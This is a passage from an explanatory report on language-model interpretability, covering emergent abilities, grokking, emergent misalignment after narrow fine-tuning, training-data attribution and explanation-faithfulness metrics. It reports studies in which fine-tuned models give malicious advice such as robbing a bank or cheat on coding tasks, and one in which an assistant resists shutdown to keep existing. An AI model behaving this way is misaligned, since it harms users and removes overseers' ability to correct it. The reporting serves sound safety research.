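| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

From the first row to the last, the number of correct tokens less than doubles, while the share of correct answers grows about 600-fold. The weakest model would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem unable to do the task.

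Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that prediction error falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. For an answer of $L$ tokens, this gives

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \exp\bigl(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\bigr)^{L},$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. The tokens of a real answer aren't independent, as they acknowledge, but the curve closely resembles the published jumps.

They tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than guessing. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives a point if the model assigns the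 highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51 scores 0, 0 and then 1.

An all-or-nothing score may still be the right one for the user. If the lender's chatbot calculates a repayment of 1,250 dollars as 1,280, getting most of the digits right is no help. In such cases usefulness does jump, even though the underlying ability grew gradually. Developers could see the jump coming by tracking the probability of each token. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the correct answers became more probable in small models whose scores were flat. They replied that this doesn't explain why the scores rise when they do, or predict the model size at which they will rise. The GPT-3 test also had only four model sizes, with nothing between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so it could have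 missed a good deal.

### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, rather than by size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size.

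On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start of training. The other four contained exam questions and maths word problems in the two languages, and on these every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters passed this threshold when trained on enough text. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower one.

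The researchers also graded the exam questions with smooth scores, such as the probability of the correct option, and the threshold was still there, so harsh scoring can't fully explain it. But a multiple-choice exam also tests whether the model has understood that it should answer with A, B, C or D, and part of the threshold may be the point where it learns this. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and how the researchers split it into tokens, so it wouldn't apply to another company's models.

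### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Companies usually train a large model once at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do this and a group that did badly.

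Suppose that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of training runs succeed at four increasing model sizes, and that a successful run gets 90% of the sums right while a failed one gets none. If a company trains one model at each size, its most likely scores are 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, which look like a threshold. Averages over many runs at each size would rise gradually, from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a smooth score, the loss on the worst token of each answer. A single run can therefore make a real jump, contrary to the simplest version of Schaeffer's argument, but the size at which it does so depends partly on chance. Successful runs did appear abruptly once the models had three layers, well before most runs succeeded. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar limit in a retrieval problem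 that no transformer can solve without a minimum number of layers.

To study something closer to an LLM, Zhao and colleagues reset part of the last layers of Qwen2.5 models to random values and trained 80 copies of each model on news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not relearned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about 25% or better. Repeating this experiment with 80 full training runs of a leading model would be too expensive for anyone.

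In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated what changes inside a model when an ability suddenly appears. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, and identified the first saved copy that could complete a given prompt, such as a repeated series of numbers. Larger models could do this earlier in training on average, and some of the smallest never could. The probability of the right token rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next.

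They then gave the earlier copy the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later one, which made up most of the difference. The earlier copy seems to have mainly lacked attention to the right positions. The researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely, but the finding is consistent with a second experiment. That experiment used an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern, and a network trained with a bias towards that pattern learned almost at once, without the long plateau.

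If one mechanism has to form before another, researchers may be able to forecast a jump in ability. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and found that the formation time of this earlier head predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). It typically gave 975 training steps' warning, about 15% of the run. Training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. The method requires researchers to know what an ability depends on, which nobody knows for most abilities of large models.

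The scoring method probably explains many of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers reported in 2022, especially where long answers were marked all or nothing. It doesn't explain the thresholds that remain under smooth scores or the runs that split into two groups, though most of that evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree on how unpredictable the jumps are. In its example, models became much better at adding large numbers when prompts told them to work step by step, which has little to do with model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists with a different score, selection of questions and prompt, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it.

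### Why studying the finished model isn't enough

Even a full account of how a trained model adds numbers wouldn't explain why it learned to add, or why another run with the same data did not. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) also note that studying only the finished model can mislead researchers about which structures its abilities depend on. Some structures may be useless side effects of training. Others may be left over from an early stage of training but so entangled with the rest of the network that removing them still does damage. An analyst who switched off one of these leftover structures would wrongly conclude that the model's ability depends on it.

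Small models are easier to study, but they contain no working version of an ability that only large models have. The importance of a mechanism can also change with size. For example, anyone who analysed only the smallest model in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison would have overestimated how much induction heads help larger models learn from demonstrations.

Some researchers therefore save copies of a model during training and look for the point at which each internal structure forms.

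### Grokking: gradual progress behind a sudden jump

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly does well on them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely explained how a network changes during training.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got all of these right, but did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

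By examining the weights and activations, they found that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle:

1. Turn $a$ and $b$ into the angles $wa$ and $wb$, with $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and represent each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Combine them using the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer $c$, compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 if $c$ is correct.
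4. Do this for several values of $k$, add up the results, and choose the $c$ with the highest total.

The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With 14 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.71, not far below the correct answer's 1. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2. The network did worse when Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from its output, and its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

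Once the researchers knew the final method, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the output contains only the five frequencies, so it falls as the circle method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises when it begins to rely on the circle method.

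| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method grows alongside the memorised answers | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Jumps to nearly 100% |

Accuracy on new pairs therefore jumped only after 8,000 passes of steady progress that did not show up in test scores. The likely cause is weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay gradually favours it. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks did not grok.

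Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only after they understood how the trained network worked, so they could not have used them to predict when the jump would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with one task. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues predicted new effects from the idea that a memorising solution and a general solution compete, and then confirmed them. This is a harder test of the idea than fitting known results. One of the effects was "ungrokking", in which a network returns from the general solution to memorising.

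### An attention pattern that comes before grammar

Chen and colleagues studied how BERT, a fairly small language model, learns from real text. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the words "builds" and "ugly" are grammatically linked to "nests", and fully trained BERT models have attention heads that specialise in such links. The model's loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Attention to grammatically linked words rose abruptly at the start of this drop. Soon afterwards, the model began to do well on BLiMP, a test in which it must choose the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair. Both changes were also visible with smooth scores.

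One event can precede another without causing it, so the researchers trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{BERT}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between two linked words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages the pattern and a negative one encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

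| Attention to linked words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Discouraging the pattern lowered the grammar score, which is much better evidence than the order of events. It isn't conclusive, because the penalty also makes it harder for the model to use neighbouring words for other purposes. The model still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it can learn some grammar by other means.

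Encouraging the pattern didn't improve grammar and made the model much worse at predicting text. Chen and colleagues suspect that a simple strategy that forms too early can crowd out others that would be more useful later. That would also explain why briefly delaying the pattern helped slightly, although the benefit faded with longer training. In ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with ability, so someone who compared only finished models might have dismissed it as unimportant.

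### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Unplanned behaviour can also appear after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model for a single job. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and the model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) followed up the discovery in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Here "emergent" doesn't refer to model size, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. It also mentions that experts surveyed before the discovery became public had not expected anything like it.

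Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not behave this way. If a lender fine-tuned a chatbot on old emails full of bad financial advice, the chatbot might therefore misbehave on other subjects too.

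*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found rates of misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35%, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters reached 40%. Researchers chose the test questions to bring out bad conduct, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so these rates don't indicate how often a model would misbehave in everyday use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. It recommends comparing each model with one fine-tuned on harmless data, and checking whether bad answers come from misalignment or just from lost ability.

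Training can cause broad misconduct even when only some of the data is bad. In sets of 6,000 examples, it was enough for a quarter to contain subtly wrong health advice, or for three quarters to contain insecure code. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, although a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. The researchers suggest that training can easily produce broad misconduct because the model already represents it.

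### Finding the persona

To look for this representation, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 questions.
2. For each feature $i$, calculate how much its average strength $\bar f_i$ has changed, $\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ before}}$.
3. Take the 1,000 features with the largest increases, add each one's direction to the original model's activations, and keep those that cause the most misconduct.
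4. Subtract the same directions in the fine-tuned models and check whether misconduct decreases.
5. Read the passages in which the remaining features are strongest.

Of the ten remaining features, the most effective activated most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned such a role in their chain of thought, for example a "bad boy persona".

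Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give harmful advice, so fine-tuning on such advice can reduce the loss by strengthening that character. The character then also affects answers on other subjects.

The feature could serve as an early warning. It separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment tests still gave 0%. The damage was easily reversed. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, though the model trained on that advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Google DeepMind had found SAEs disappointing for detecting concepts its researchers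 had already chosen, but here SAEs helped researchers discover a concept.

### How far the persona explains the behaviour

Experiments that add and subtract a direction give good evidence that it can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through it. No single feature reproduced the mixture of misconduct seen in any fine-tuned model. The toxic persona feature, for instance, led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that most of the features that changed most had no obvious connection to alignment. Among those with a clear connection, features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and being an assistant became weaker.

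The persona also doesn't explain why the model learns more than the narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn a narrow solution if training includes an extra penalty on changes to its predictions. But the broad solution has a lower loss and withstands small disturbances better, which may be why ordinary training reaches it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions a complementary account by Minegishi and colleagues, based on superposition. If the directions for insecure code and malice overlap, training that strengthens one would also strengthen the other.

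Later work has strengthened the persona account by examining models before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified persona directions before any fine-tuning and compared their influence with that of random directions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. But nobody has traced step by step how an example of insecure code strengthens the malicious character, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

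OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that they had an easy case. They knew which behaviour to look for, it was common, and the fine-tuning was short enough to leave most of the model unchanged. Finding an unknown behaviour after months of varied training would be much harder.

Developers could try to prevent the problem by screening the training data, but data that passes a screen for harmful content can still make a model misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists several studies that produced the effect with harmless or unrelated data. Developers therefore also have reason to examine a trained model's internal activity as well as its answers to test questions. In one model that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks, the toxic persona feature was more active than before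 that training, although the model scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

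## Can an answer be traced to the training data?

The researchers who made GPT-4o malicious by fine-tuning it on insecure code knew which examples were responsible, because they had added them. For most answers, nobody knows which training examples were responsible. If the lender's chatbot writes that restaurants often fail in their first year, the claim may come from one news article or from thousands of web pages. Training-data attribution tries to find the source by estimating how the answer would change if the developers had left a given document out of training.

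An analyst can test how each training example affects a small model's answer by leaving that example out and retraining. If the lender's trees take ten seconds to train, doing this for each of 317,000 loans takes 37 days on one computer, or less on several. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open LLM, contains 3.2 billion documents. The same procedure would take 3.2 billion training runs, and few developers can afford even a second run.

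### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model alone. The statistical idea dates from the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adapted it to LLMs. If $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer, the influence of document $z$ is

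$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. From right to left, the terms are:

- $\nabla L(z,\theta)$, the gradient of the model's prediction error on the document. It gives the direction in which the document pushes each parameter.
- $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average error on all the training data curves as the parameters change. It makes the push count for more in directions that the other documents hardly constrain.
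- $\nabla f(\theta)$, which gives the change in the answer's log-probability as each parameter changes.

With $N$ training documents, leaving one out changes $f$ by about $-I_f(z)/N$.

Suppose a model predicts the same delay for every payment, and it learned from three payments that were 2, 4 and 9 days late. It predicts their average, 5 days. If the error on a payment is half the squared difference, the gradient for the third payment is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1, so its influence on the prediction is 4. The formula therefore estimates that leaving it out would lower the prediction by 4/3, or about 1.33 days. The true drop is 2 days, because the other two payments average 3. The estimate is off because the formula is exact only for tiny changes, and removing a third of the data is a large one. With 1,000 payments, it would be off by 0.1%.

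For an LLM, the main obstacle is $H$, which has one entry for every pair of parameters, or $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues approximated $H$ with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of $H$ from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two tables contain about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion.

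The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique point of lowest error, but developers stop training an LLM well before that. Modifying $H$ avoids the problem, but the formula then estimates something slightly different, namely how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the document better while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss some effects, such as a circuit forming only because of certain documents.

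### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with this answer. One was about Israeli coalition politics and said that a government had "no right to continue existing".

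For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal tells the departing crew that it enjoys working with people. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages share the answer's theme but little of its wording. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training text rather than from sophisticated planning.

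Even in the large models, a passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

The researchers could search only a small part of the training text, so they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they found. They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. They also analysed base models smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that wrote many of the answers, so the results concern how a model could produce such an answer, not why the assistant produced it.

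No single passage explained an answer. Few passages had an influence above 0.1, the level at which one more copy in the training data would make the answer about 10% more probable. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages (100,000 out of 10 million) accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question.

### Searching the whole corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar, a method for searching all of a model's training data. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages (160 billion tokens), compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stored the results. The index takes up 87 terabytes, but it works for any number of questions. TrackStar corrects the gradients for curvature, scales them to equal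 length so that long passages don't dominate, and finds the passages whose gradients are most similar to the answer's.

Retraining would have taken too much compute, so the researchers tested a retrieved passage's influence by giving the finished model one more training step on it and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table compares TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, which searches by similarity of meaning, on about 5,400 factual questions.

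| Method | Top ten include a passage that states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The passages that best state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the passage TrackStar ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the Ethiopian name. A reader who saw only a biography that stated the fact would wrongly assume that the model had learned it there.

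An extra step at the end of training differs from leaving a passage out at the beginning. Chang and colleagues suspect that this makes very common facts hard to trace, because the model learns them early and the passages that taught them have small gradients by the end, so they get low scores. Some of the top-scoring passages were noise, such as a podcast listing for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

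OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for exact matches between a model's answer and its full training data, rather than estimating influence. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data is 4.6 trillion tokens. The system indexes every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so a single lookup finds the longest match starting at any point in the answer. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. When the model correctly solved a competition problem, OLMoTrace found one line of the model's calculation word for word in the data from the later stages of training.

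A match shows that the model had the chance to learn the wording. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the match as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The model might have written the same line without that document, and a document that taught it the idea in other words wouldn't show up as a match. Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks up the exact matches, so OLMoTrace often no longer ranks the true source first for longer snippets.

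### How well do the estimates predict retraining?

The standard test of a tracing method is to retrain the model without each of several random sets of training examples and check whether the method predicted which removals would change the answer most. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ran this test in *MAGIC* on a 2-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on instructions. When they removed 1% of the examples, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual results was 0.97. EK-FAC and another established method did no better than chance.

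MAGIC is more accurate because it follows the actual training run. It gives every example $i$ a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and works backwards through all the training steps to calculate how the final answer depends on each weight. The predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is then

$$\Delta f \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

The predictions get worse as the set grows, since this is still a straight-line estimate. The calculation also takes three to five times as long as training the model and must be repeated for each new answer. That is practical for a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a large model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for many answers by measuring combinations of them, but the largest language model they tested had 92 million parameters.

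Ilyas and Engstrom also held the random seed fixed, because two runs on the same data otherwise produce different models. Part of any single answer may therefore come from the seed rather than the data. With the seed fixed, MAGIC's estimates apply to one particular model. The older methods estimate how training would turn out on average, which is partly why they did badly here. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead examines how removing data shifts the range of models that training might produce.

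In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) apply the idea behind ContextCite to training data. For each of up to 1,000 overlapping subsets of the data, they learn a small adjustment to the model's activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. They then measure how each adjustment changes the prediction and use the LASSO to identify which individual examples matter. On models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE predicted the effects of real retraining better than the methods they compared it with and was more than 12 times as fast. But 1,000 measurements can identify the important examples among 11.4 million only if there are few of them. Their calculation assumes about 50, and they report that influence was concentrated in a few examples in their data. The assumption looks doubtful for the answers that Grosse and colleagues studied, which drew on a great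 many passages.

A method can also predict the size of an effect without showing what the influential documents have in common with the answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern, and training a second small model on the rest. For the questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether attribution methods picked out the removed sentences. For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential had the property. For words like "himself", the share was at most 30%, though many of the other sentences were related ("the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself").

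Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. This may not be entirely due to the methods. The researchers had removed all the sentences they could find that mentioned both halves, along with many that mentioned only one, yet the accuracy of the model trained on Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Their search may have missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes guess the right option from other clues. In either case, for many of these facts, the answer did not depend on any short list of sentences.

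### Worked procedures or stored answers

When a model solves a maths problem, it might be repeating a solution from its training text or applying a method it has learned. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared these possibilities by using EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on a model's answers. The study used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and asked each 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

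| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer found in the top 500 documents | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| Reasoning answer found in the top 500 documents | 7.4% of questions | 0% of questions |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to some of the reasoning steps in the 5 million documents, but not among the most influential ones. For slope questions, the influential documents often showed how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or in computer code. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas the documents that helped with factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next.

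This is fairly good evidence that the models had learned procedures, at least for simple maths. EK-FAC's poor results in the MAGIC test are a reason for caution, but Ruis and colleagues tested the method themselves on a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Retraining the model without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered its accuracy more than retraining it without randomly chosen ones. The comparison between questions also relies on overall patterns, which are more reliable than any single document's score.

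A larger problem is that the sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, so stored solutions could have been in the rest. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such easy sums, and they don't claim that models never retrieve solutions. They also left out the fine-tuning data, which might well contain worked examples of the same kinds of problem.

### What disclosure would solve

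Most of this research used open models or took place inside the companies that owned the data. Liu and colleagues note that training corpora are often proprietary. Developers may not even describe their data in general terms. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, notes that the makers of a comparable model had not shared the composition of their data. Anthropic's researchers confirmed why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian by searching its training data, which an outside investigator could not have done.

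Publishing the training text would let anyone search it for matches, count how often a claim appears, and check whether it contains test questions. Influence functions would also require the model's parameters, and MAGIC would require the order of the data and the exact training settings as well. Publication could expose personal information and copyrighted work. A company could avoid some of this by running a service like OLMoTrace itself, since users need to see only short excerpts.

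Disclosing training data helps less with models trained in several stages. Only about 0.03% of the tokens in OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training data belong to the last stage, which teaches the model to act as an assistant, but a few thousand examples at that stage can change a model's behaviour on every subject. A developer could publish these examples, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training material by attempting tasks. Removing one early attempt changes the model slightly, which changes its later attempts too. *RL-IF* (2026) studied this in simulated robots, where the effect of a single record was so faint that the researchers removed 4,096 at a time and averaged over 32 reruns. A published log of all the attempts would show what the model learned from, but not what it would have produced if some of them had been removed.

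When a model is trained on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, tracing an answer to that text may not reveal the original source. Suppose the lender's chatbot learned to assess restaurants from 10,000 model-written case studies. Attribution might correctly identify those case studies, but they reflect what the model that wrote them had learned about restaurants, perhaps from data that a different company keeps secret. Labels that state which model wrote a text, and from what prompt, would at least show where to look next. Tracing the answer further would require access to that model's training data.

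Even full disclosure of the training data would not help when influence is spread over very many documents. If 5,000 pages say that restaurants often fail, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, just as removing one of eight flipped demonstrations from a prompt does. A near-zero influence score for each page is therefore the correct answer to the counterfactual question. Asking about all 5,000 pages together is more useful, but adding up their separate scores can badly underestimate their joint effect. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy. It checked its method by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, which was feasible because each model had only 67 million parameters.

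## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right?

Researchers can check a document's estimated influence by retraining a small model without it, but few other explanations allow such a direct check. If a decision tree refuses an applicant because her income is below 40,000 dollars and she has missed three payments, anyone can follow the two splits and see the reasons. An LLM has no list of true reasons to check an explanation against. Its parameters fully determine its predictions, but nobody can turn 8 billion numbers into reasons without using one of the explanation methods being tested.

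Researchers test an explanation by checking its consequences. If it is right, for example, deleting the words it lists as important should change the model's answer, and people who have read it should be better at predicting the model's answers.

### Deleting the words that mattered

Suppose a model gives "she will repay" a probability of 0.92, and an attribution method highlights a few words on the applicant's page. Without those words the probability is 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.85. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for such a test in 2020:

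$$\text{comprehensiveness} = 0.92 - 0.40 = 0.52, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 0.92 - 0.85 = 0.07.$$

This explanation does well on both measures. High comprehensiveness means that the model's prediction depended on the words. Low sufficiency means that the words were almost enough by themselves to produce the prediction, so a low score is better, despite the name.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can also disagree. Suppose the page reads "She has never missed a payment and has a steady job", and two methods highlight different words.

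| Highlighted | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| "steady job" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Deleting "never" turns a good record into a bad one, so the first explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness. But "never" means nothing on its own, so the second scores higher on sufficiency. Both scores are correct because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the term "faithful" leaves such choices open, and that people must make them based on what the explanation is for. They examined a US bank's proposed method, based on Shapley values, for choosing which reasons to give rejected applicants. The legal setting justified some of the method's choices but left others unresolved.

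Small changes to the scoring matter too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same two names but counts only whether the answer changes, so a fall to 0.40 counts the same as a fall to 0.01. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a version that accounts for the model's output for a blank input. If the model gives "she will repay" 0.80 for a blank input, the highlighted words in the first example recover only (0.85 − 0.80)/(0.92 − 0.80), or 42%, of the rise from 0.80 to 0.92, which makes the sufficiency of 0.07 look much less impressive.

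Deletion also damages the text, so a fall in probability may be a reaction to the damage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts a deletion test as valid only if the model was trained on inputs altered in that way, which is rarely true of chatbots. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the scores can be unfair when different methods' highlights remove different amounts of information. Damaged text is also a problem for the $R^2$ that ProxySPEX uses, which covers many random deletions. A good score on any of these tests is useful, but it shows only that an explanation predicts the effects of deletion, not that it is right about the original page.

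### Predicting the next answer

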